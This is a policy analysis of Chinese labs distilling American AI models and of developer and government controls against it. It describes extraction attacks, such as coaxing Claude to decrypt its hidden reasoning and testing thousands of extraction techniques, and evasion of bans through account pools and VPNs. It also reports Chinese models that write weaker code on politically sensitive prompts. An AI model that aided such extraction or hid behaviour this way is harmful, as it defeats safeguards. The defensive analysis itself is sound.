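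Toner told the Senate committee that companies could not steal a whole model through distillation, and that it was unlikely to be the only, "or even primary", reason Chinese companies keep up. She spoke in April, when the public total was 16 million exchanges. The later figures strengthen her view that the practice is extensive. They have less bearing on her doubts about its importance, which are based on the other things that go into a model, including algorithms, chips and skilled researchers.

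Lambert's doubts are about the training process. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces helps when a model enters a new field, but it comes at the start of a long process that ends with a lot of reinforcement learning. As companies have expanded that last stage, copying has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Open research projects have struggled to use the newest models, and often get better results from a smaller one. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on a researcher's blog, likewise calls distillation a very good way to start a model off but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

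Nobody can tell from the finished Chinese models how much distillation improved them. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that outsiders don't have. Chinese models do better on tests of software and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would focusing on abilities that customers pay for.

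The gap between the two countries' models is only slightly more informative about the effect of distillation. Epoch AI's average of seven months covers years both before and after late 2024, by which time large-scale distillation had reportedly begun. Even a steady gap would not show that distillation had no effect, because the gap might have widened without it.

For state use, which abilities transfer may matter more than the overall gap. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can make a student model better at dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little on either subject. It adds that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. The claim about safeguards is plausible, because a student model copies only what is in its training data and a company can leave out the refusals. The claim about dangerous abilities is harder to judge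 without details of the experiments. Kimi K3 did badly in the British and American tests on browser flaws after Moonshot had sent Claude many millions of requests, which is a reason not to expect too much from distillation.

Z.ai's delayed flagship model may be the closest thing to a test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. If better American defences partly caused the delay, as The Business Times' sources said, then Z.ai did depend on it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs such as Z.ai and milder for large companies with plenty of their own data. If Z.ai eventually releases the model and it is about as good as its rivals, that will support the prediction. A lasting decline at Z.ai and Moonshot, while Alibaba and ByteDance keep up, would suggest that the independent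 labs relied on American models much more than Lambert and Toner think.

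## How developers restrict access

In mid-2026, American law left most decisions about Chinese customers to the developers. It restricted a few of the newest models, but American companies could legally sell access to the rest, even to Chinese companies on a Pentagon blacklist, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. The developers disagreed about which of these customers to accept, so a company that one refused could often buy from another.

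### Rules by location

OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on the list and are therefore unsupported. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen are on it, so inclusion is not a reliable sign of good relations with the United States.

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their traffic in July. BNN Bloomberg (2024) described this as enforcement of an existing policy. Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai) posted notices promoting their own models as replacements. The block may have sent business to both companies, which Anthropic later accused of distilling Claude.

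Developers enforce location rules mostly by checking network addresses, which show the location of the last computer to relay a request, not of the person who wrote it. The rules stop people who don't hide their location and companies that obey their suppliers' terms, but a VPN or a reseller is enough to get around them. Anthropic found that most of the accounts Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests to Claude appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

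Network addresses can also mislead a developer about honest customers. The Decoder described a programmer who got a warning from OpenAI about traffic from unsupported regions and tried to block it, but couldn't tell which of several API keys was responsible. After repeated questions, OpenAI's support team said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The apparent cause was a small program that accounted for about 5% of the traffic and ran on Cloudflare's servers, which are spread around the world.

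The rule also bars people in China who have no connection to the state or who have reason to fear it. A human rights lawyer in Shanghai, for example, cannot use Claude under the rule, and neither can the police.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to limit their own users to Anthropic's supported regions. A German company that builds a chatbot on Claude can't offer it in Shanghai, and Anthropic may suspend the German company's access if any of its users break the rule. This gives honest businesses a reason to check where their users are, but does little to deter resellers that already break the terms.

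### Rules by ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on companies in China to cover Chinese-controlled companies anywhere. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for restricting Chinese companies' access to Claude. It said Chinese law can force these companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever they operate. It also said their foreign subsidiaries could use Claude to distil models and compete with American companies, a reason that is at least partly commercial.

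According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the ban covers any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a country where Claude isn't available. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

A Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a technology company in Hangzhou passes a location test, because Singapore is a supported country, but fails the ownership test. If the Hangzhou company instead owns only 40% of a Singapore software firm, its stake is below the 50% line, but the firm may still fail the general test of control. If one Singaporean founder owns the other 60%, the founder is probably in charge. But if that 60% is split among hundreds of small investors and the Hangzhou company appoints most of the board, the firm is probably under Chinese control. Anthropic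 can't see who owns the firm or appoints its board from the firm's account data.

The announcement doesn't specify how to count indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns 80% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of an Indonesian start-up, multiplying the stakes gives 48%. But the Chinese company has a majority at each step, so it can probably control the start-up. The general test would presumably still cover this case.

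The rule also covers companies that few people would consider a threat. As worded, it seems to bar the Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars, because China's Geely owns most of it. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much influence Beijing could have over Volvo through Geely, which is presumably less than it has over a state arms manufacturer.

A company can evade the rule by hiding its owner, as MiniMax did with its shell company. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Anthropic had acknowledged difficulty enforcing the rule and had announced measures in early July 2026 to close some of the loopholes.

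In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon includes all three parent companies on its list of firms it accuses of having ties to the Chinese military.

OpenAI said it allows certain Chinese-owned companies to use its models in countries where it can apply security measures and watch for misuse. In June it cut off API users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported the matter to the US government. Google said that its terms also forbid distillation, and that sophisticated users can get around geographic restrictions. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks companies based in China should not get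 the most advanced models from any country.

A reasonable argument for OpenAI's policy is that a developer can more easily monitor a subsidiary that signs up under its own name than one that buys through a reseller. Anthropic's ban did not keep Alibaba from using Claude, since the largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured came months after the ban. But the ban forced Alibaba to obtain thousands of false accounts, and it gave Anthropic grounds to close them without first proving harm. OpenAI's permission did not prevent suspected distillation by people connected to Alibaba.

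The table applies the three companies' policies, as they stood in mid-2026, to some example customers.

| Customer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up in Shanghai | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A locally owned company in Hong Kong | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Tencent's Singapore subsidiary | Refuses | Accepts, with monitoring | Accepts |
| A Singapore firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder | Depends on who controls it | Accepts | Accepts |

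Meta and xAI are harder to compare with the other developers. Meta sets the rules for its Llama models in the terms people accept when they download the weights. The terms for Llama 4 exclude companies based in the European Union, where Meta disagreed with regulators, but not companies based in China. xAI sells its newest Grok models as a service but has published the weights of older ones. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, though not those of their best models, and the rules in the table don't apply to downloaded copies.

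### Identity checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove their identity in April 2026. Individuals need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give a legal name, an address and a business registration number, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The company can require a check when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from China, and it bans accounts that fail. TechInformed reported that Anthropic had already tightened checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which it considered the most common routes for fraud.

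The identity check tests whether a real person with a genuine document is behind an account, but not whom that person works for or who will use the account later. A Chinese citizen living in Canada would probably pass, and so would a contractor's employee who lives there and works for Chinese state security.

Identity checks are probably most effective against bulk fraud. Alibaba ran more than 3,500 accounts at the height of its campaign, and finding that many people willing to show a passport would cost much more than inventing that many names. But a reseller can pay people to verify accounts and then take them over. A shell company can also have a valid registration number, which shows that the company exists but not who owns it.

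Someone using a stolen API key bypasses the check, because the key's owner has already passed it or was never asked to take it. In one criminal case, Anthropic found that a hacker had used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Honest people who fail the check are likely to have an expired passport, a temporary paper document or only a digital ID, none of which Anthropic accepts. They can try again or contact the company. Others will refuse to take the check. TechRadar reported worries that Anthropic would use the images for other purposes. Anthropic denies this and says it will not train models on the images, which are held by an outside company, Persona. These assurances may not satisfy a dissident who has good reason to stay anonymous.

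### Rules by purpose

Developers also forbid certain uses, such as building weapons or breaking into networks, whoever the customer is. They enforce these rules through refusals, classifiers and bans. These rules are the control best suited to requests from unknown users, such as the one Moonshot relayed to Claude about camera footage.

The main weakness is that developers often can't tell what a request is for. In two cases in Anthropic's September report, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins. They described the work largely as a search for medicines, and it may have been, but the same methods can produce poisons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through. The company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge what experts intend to do with new compounds. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for breaking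 its rules on location.

Anthropic's location rule therefore let it act when its purpose rule had not. But if someone in a supported country had done the same research, Anthropic could not easily have detected a violation of either rule.

Other uses look harmless until someone examines thousands of requests together. A China-based company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary request for role-play, and no single conversation revealed that the company was deceiving its customers for money. An influence operation that asks for one social media post at a time could be just as hard to recognise.

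Purpose rules also affect people doing legitimate work, especially in security and biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards downgraded some responses without telling the user. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it would have needed time to make one robust. It could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner (Willison, 2026). After a backlash, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

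The original reasoning for silent safeguards had some merit, because they would make it harder to test which extraction techniques work. One Chinese lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. But silent safeguards also affect honest users, who can't appeal a restriction they don't know about and may rely on a poor answer because they think it is the model's best.

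Bans can also block legitimate users. Anthropic admitted that it had automatically banned some customers by mistake when it tightened its filters against programs that imitate Claude Code, according to VentureBeat.

A ban may only briefly interrupt a well-organised group. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In February, Anthropic reported that another reseller network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced the ones it lost. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban the accounts together. This should disrupt the organisation more than closing them one by one, as long as it has no reserve accounts that Anthropic has missed.

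### Limits on what the model reveals

The ban on training competing models also applies to American companies. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had restricted use of Claude by rival labs, including xAI. Because Anthropic can't identify every competitor, it has tried to make Claude's output less useful for training.

Customers see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but Claude needs the full text to continue a long task. The API therefore gives the customer the encrypted reasoning in what Anthropic calls a thinking block, and the customer's software sends the block back with the next request. Some labs found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing the conversation around a block.

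Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking" with Fable 5.1 to prevent this. The API checks that each block of Claude's reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. Customers can choose to have the API remove the block instead, and Claude then answers without that reasoning. On several models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so labs can't easily move saved conversations to a new account after a ban.

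According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. The exemption for older accounts probably makes them more valuable to resellers and thieves.

The check also affects honest programmers whose software edits conversations in progress, most commonly to shorten a long one so that it fits within the model's limits. Anthropic offers replacements for this and some other kinds of editing, but programmers have to rewrite their software to use them. If they let the API drop the blocks in the meantime, Claude may write much more text, and they pay for that text.

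According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens labs could extract by 90 to 99%. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The measures included lower usage limits for suspects and charges for some malicious requests, even when the sender received nothing usable.

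This is a large reduction, but what remains could still be useful. By the rough estimate given earlier, Alibaba's exchanges contained at least 1.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 15 billion, and about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. This comparison overstates how much reasoning data Alibaba would have left, because its exchanges included much more than reasoning. Anthropic's measures also don't hide Claude's final answers or stop a lab from using Claude to grade another model's work.

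A detection system with a very low error rate can still flag many innocent customers. Anthropic put the false-positive rate of its system below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, and a million accounts include 1,000 distillers, a system that catches 90% of distillers would find 900 of them and could also flag about 1,000 innocent customers. A second check before any ban would help, and Anthropic's system does have two stages.

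Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how much distillation matters. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions on models. The decision is simpler for Anthropic, because distillation helps its competitors whether or not it endangers anyone.

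### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a developer vets an organisation before letting it use a model's most dangerous abilities. This makes refusal the default, whereas under the controls described so far, developers mostly accept customers unless they have a reason to refuse them.

Anthropic sells Fable to the general public, with strong safeguards against hacking, and reserves its Mythos models for selected organisations. The US government helped decide who received Mythos 5. After an export restriction, it gave Anthropic limited permission to release the model to specific federal agencies and companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). OpenAI also scaled back its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of the models that worried China's minister of state security, is meant for vetted security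 teams.

Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and found no malicious hacking with any Mythos model. That is encouraging but not surprising, since few people had access and all of them had something to lose. Anthropic could also report only the misuse it noticed.

Small organisations are the most likely to go without access. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need a powerful bug-finding model as much as a bank does, but has no compliance department to fill in the forms. Hospitals and power companies in countries that the US government distrusts also need to repair their systems, and they may end up using a Chinese open-weight model that attackers can use too.

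An employee of a vetted organisation may still misuse the model, or hackers may steal the organisation's credentials. The developer therefore has to monitor how approved customers use the model, but some business contracts prevent it from keeping their data. Anthropic found researchers linked to foreign states abusing such contracts in their biology work. It concluded that advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only through trusted programmes that check institutions and store enough data to detect misuse.

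### When one developer's strictness sends users elsewhere

Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills is the best evidence that a developer's safeguards can work. But Zhipu's employees chose their two substitutes, Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

The effort to protect Fable therefore succeeded, but Zhipu still got hacking help from other American models. One of these was an older Anthropic model, so a developer that protects only its newest model can shift misuse to its older ones. Anthropic has since restricted the transfer of conversations from its more advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards.

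A safeguard can still be useful when the users it blocks switch to another model. How much Zhipu lost depends on how much better Fable was at hacking than the substitutes. If another developer's model was nearly as good, Zhipu lost little more than the time it took to switch. One developer's rule is therefore more effective when its competitors have similar rules, but even if every American developer were equally strict, users could still turn to the best open-weight model.

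OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share signs of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This can help one company recognise a campaign that another has already found, but the companies don't follow the same rules. Three months after Bloomberg's article, OpenAI and Google were still selling to Singapore subsidiaries that Anthropic refuses.

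Zhou reports that Anthropic has urged other developers and the cloud companies to adopt defences like its own, because otherwise distillers will move to less protected services. The argument is sound, and Zhipu's behaviour supports it. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if they did, because its defences cost it revenue and inconvenience some customers, who might leave for a less demanding competitor.

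### The security of model weights

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would escape all of these controls, including trusted access, just as users of open-weight models do. The thief could also read the model's full reasoning traces. A closely guarded model such as Mythos would be an obvious target.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found Anthropic and OpenAI vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter said both companies were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, created the scale to rate how well developers protect their model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers (Faisal,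 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. The company added that it limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers, AsiaOne reported. OpenAI and RAND did not immediately comment.

Anthropic's objection is fair, because reviewers who can't inspect a system may overlook its defences, but they may also miss weaknesses, so the true level of security could be higher or lower than they estimate. Outsiders can't tell which while the reviews and the companies' security measures remain secret. The finding is still plausible, because Chinese hackers have broken into American telecommunications companies and probably into systems used by intelligence agencies. To keep them out, a young software company would have to defend itself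 better than those organisations did.

The reviews described a weakness but did not allege that anyone had stolen a model. A thief would need a large server to run one, and newer models would probably overtake the stolen copy within months. But any software flaws the thief had found with it by then could remain useful for years.

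## Government controls on chips, models and services

A developer's rules apply only to people who use its models. Governments can restrict the chips used to train those models and punish foreigners who ignore a developer's terms. In December 2026, American law restricted the sale of chips much more tightly than the sale of access to models trained on them.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send goods, software or technology to a particular country or customer. This power is easy to apply to chip shipments but hard to apply when someone in Shenzhen queries a model hosted in Virginia, because the model never leaves the United States.

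| What a state might control | American rule in early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Exports of advanced AI chips to China need a licence | Smuggling, and sales the government approves |
| Rented computing | A licence may be needed if the provider knows the work is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | Commercial training on chips outside China |
| Model weights | No general rule for AI models | Closed weights lack a rule of their own, and published weights fall outside export law |
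| Use of a model as a service | No general rule, but Commerce has restricted particular models | Developers choose most of their own customers |
| Published research | Outside export law | Anyone can read it |

### Chip sales since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for the most advanced AI chips going to China, and for much of the equipment used to make them. The chip restriction covered only those that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, responded with the H800, which was about as powerful as the restricted H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

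Commerce closed that gap in October 2023 by relying mainly on a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, against a limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400. But it moved data in and out of memory faster than the H100 did, which helps a trained model answer users quickly.

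The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with the US government taking a 25% cut. The H200 scores about the same as the H100, so it is more than six times as powerful as the H20 and far above the 2023 limit. A January 2026 rule set conditions, including that a chip's shipments to China could not exceed half its shipments to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

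In a little over three years, the United States went from barring sales of a class of chip to China to allowing them under a quota. Supporters argue mainly that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and give Nvidia money for research. Opponents argue that Chinese labs are short of computing power and that the H200 relieves the shortage. Both arguments can be true, but sales help Chinese labs immediately, while the dependence lasts only until Chinese chips are good enough to replace American ones.

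### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Trump approved H200 sales to China the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, according to PBS News.

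Export controls on chips can still be useful when some chips are smuggled, because smugglers charge a premium and their customers can't easily get repairs. But catching every smuggler would not have stopped lawful sales, and *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 congressional report by the Select Committee on the CCP, found that China lawfully bought large volumes of advanced AI chips and remained the largest market for chipmaking equipment.

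Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, for example in Malaysia, so that only data crosses the border. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew a customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary commercial lab would not tell its provider of such a purpose, even if the PLA later used the model.

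In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control this kind of rental as it controls exports. Moonshot's reported worry about losing its overseas computing suggests that such a rule would matter to Chinese labs. But rental has an advantage over sale for the United States, because a provider can cut off a customer it comes to distrust, which is impossible once an H200 is in Shanghai. It would therefore be strange to ban renting a chip while approving its sale.

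In early December, Congress was about to decide on other chip restrictions. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the annual defence bill that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. It contained three bills on chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). In their original versions, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China much as it reviews arms sales; the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location; and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does, and extend American controls to fill any remaining gaps.

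Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that a US defence bill containing three measures on chip exports to China was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for a final vote. A year earlier, the House had left the Chip Security Act out of its defence bill (Akin, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025). That bill also omitted the Remote Access Security Act, which was not among the three measures AIAIAI.FYI listed in 2026.

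### The 10²⁶ threshold for model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for AI Diffusion. It mostly set worldwide limits on chip exports, but it also included the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, and it did not treat a model's answers to a foreign customer as an export.

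A common estimate of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under half the threshold. Few if any released models exceeded the threshold when Commerce wrote the rule, which was meant for the next generation of models.

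The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and planned to rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Those objections were mostly about the chip limits, but the decision also ended the control on model weights. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, published its recommendations for strengthening the framework on 15 May.

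In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He did not publish a list of them. Under the 2025 rule's threshold, Anthropic could therefore have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad without a licence.

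Only Anthropic can check the figures, but the admission is slightly against its interests. The company wants tight chip controls, and they look less decisive if a lab can reach the frontier with less computing. (Kaplan did add that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.)

The threshold failed because training has become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Over the 23 months from January 2025 to December 2026, that is a factor of about 30, so abilities that once took 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 3 × 10²⁴. Commerce could not have solved the problem just by lowering the threshold, because a limit low enough to catch new models would also catch many weak ones. DeepSeek's V3, which by late 2026 was an old model that anyone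 could download, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the company's published figures.

Kaplan also wrote that outsiders' estimates of Claude's training had typically been too high. A regulator would therefore have to rely on the developer's own count. Licence rules would have done little about theft, because hackers who steal a model's weights would ignore them.

### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

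Commerce took a different approach in 2026 by naming specific models. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented extension of export controls to models and to the provision of access to them. Anthropic needed a licence to provide Mythos or Fable to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

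The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Greenberg Traurig described in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It could hardly have complied any other way at short notice, because a developer can't determine a customer's nationality from their address and payment card.

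The order kept the models from Chinese intelligence, but also from hospitals in Canada and banks in Ohio. Commerce first restored access for selected organisations. On 30 June, it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The 18 days ended without a court ruling on whether the export law covers access to a model's answers. The law covers items and technology, and a customer who gets an answer from Fable does not receive the model itself. Anthropic might have argued in court that the order went beyond the statute, but it complied instead. Other developers therefore know that Commerce is willing to send such a letter, but not whether a judge would uphold it.

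### The White House memo and the threat of sanctions

The government first responded to distillation without asking Congress to act. In an April 2026 memo to agency heads, Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese actors of copying American models. The memo set out plans to give American developers intelligence on the campaigns, including the copiers' tactics, and to help companies build defences, according to Axios. The agencies carried out some of these plans in a public advisory in September. The memo created no new offence or penalty, and left developers mainly responsible for detecting distillers.

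In July, the Treasury threatened sanctions, which would go much further than the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Entity List requires a licence for exports to a listed company, but it does not stop Americans from using that company's products, and it does not clearly cover the company's use of an American model over the internet. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and still sent Claude millions of requests in 2026. Treasury sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it, which would cut off its paying customers and suppliers in the United States.

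Sanctions would probably be less effective against model weights that anyone can download for free. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, which may or may not include model weights.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that it would take "all necessary measures", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). It called the American position "AI hegemony". The ministry also cited the similar release dates of Chinese and leading American models as evidence against copying. That is a fair reply to the claim about Fable and Kimi K3, which came out close together, but a company can release a model in the same month as a rival and still have trained it on the rival's older models. The ministry made a stronger point when it noted that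 American companies also distil Chinese models.

Zhou reports that by mid-October the administration had not added any company to the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks suggested that companies' own defences might make government intervention less urgent.

### The House bill on model extraction

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, is the most direct attempt to legislate against distillation. Two Republicans introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, presumably mostly for investigators.

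As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as querying a closed model to extract its abilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume and pattern of requests, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

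The last of the three conditions makes the definition very broad. A breach of contract is enough, even if the customer used a real name and a valid credit card. Anthropic could therefore change what counts as an attack under federal law by editing its terms of service. The bill also applies to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so a start-up in Paris that fine-tuned its model on Claude's answers could be put on the same list as Alibaba. The bill would not cover an American start-up that did the same. It also would not cover anyone who distilled a closed Chinese model, because it protects only models with American owners.

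The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and those who sold them fraudulent accounts. It would then publish the attackers' names. Being named would carry no automatic penalty, but the president could impose sanctions. A committee of officials would have to vote on whether to add the attackers, and any companies they own at least half of, to the Entity List. But the text ties this vote to attacks that occur after the State Department finishes its first assessment. Read literally, it would not require a vote on the campaigns of 2026, although the companies behind them could still face sanctions. The drafters may not have intended this exception.

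Under the bill, a service is not a fraudulent account provider merely because it disguises people's location so that they can express themselves freely online. This should protect VPNs used by dissidents.

FDD Action (2026), FDD's lobbying arm, supports the bill because it would close a "loophole" that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He gave no method for the longer estimate, which is much higher than Lambert's and Toner's doubts would suggest. The bill would not close the loophole, because it would punish companies only after they had the data. Whether the threat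 of punishment would deter them depends on how much business they want to do outside China.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that some advocates feared a crackdown on distillation would lead to restrictions on open-weight models in general, including those that were not distilled. The bill is broad enough to give that fear some support, but it has no provision on people who only download a listed company's model.

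### Chinese models inside the United States

In November 2026, a report by two House committees, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, examined three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere had built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny read did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking a law.

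The report's 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose that the government test Chinese models systematically.

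In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap. Congress later had to set aside $5 billion to "rip and replace" that equipment. The chairmen argue that models are even worse, because a company can rename one and build it into other products until nobody can trace it.

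DoorDash's evidence, however, suggests that Chinese models are much easier to replace than equipment on thousands of radio masts. The company had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use. It told the committees that replacing one could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its uses almost immediately. Airbnb ran its Qwen models on computers in the United States, so no conversation had to pass through China. The report's argument about hidden behaviour is stronger. It cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A company could use such a model for years without noticing, which is a good reason for the testing programme.

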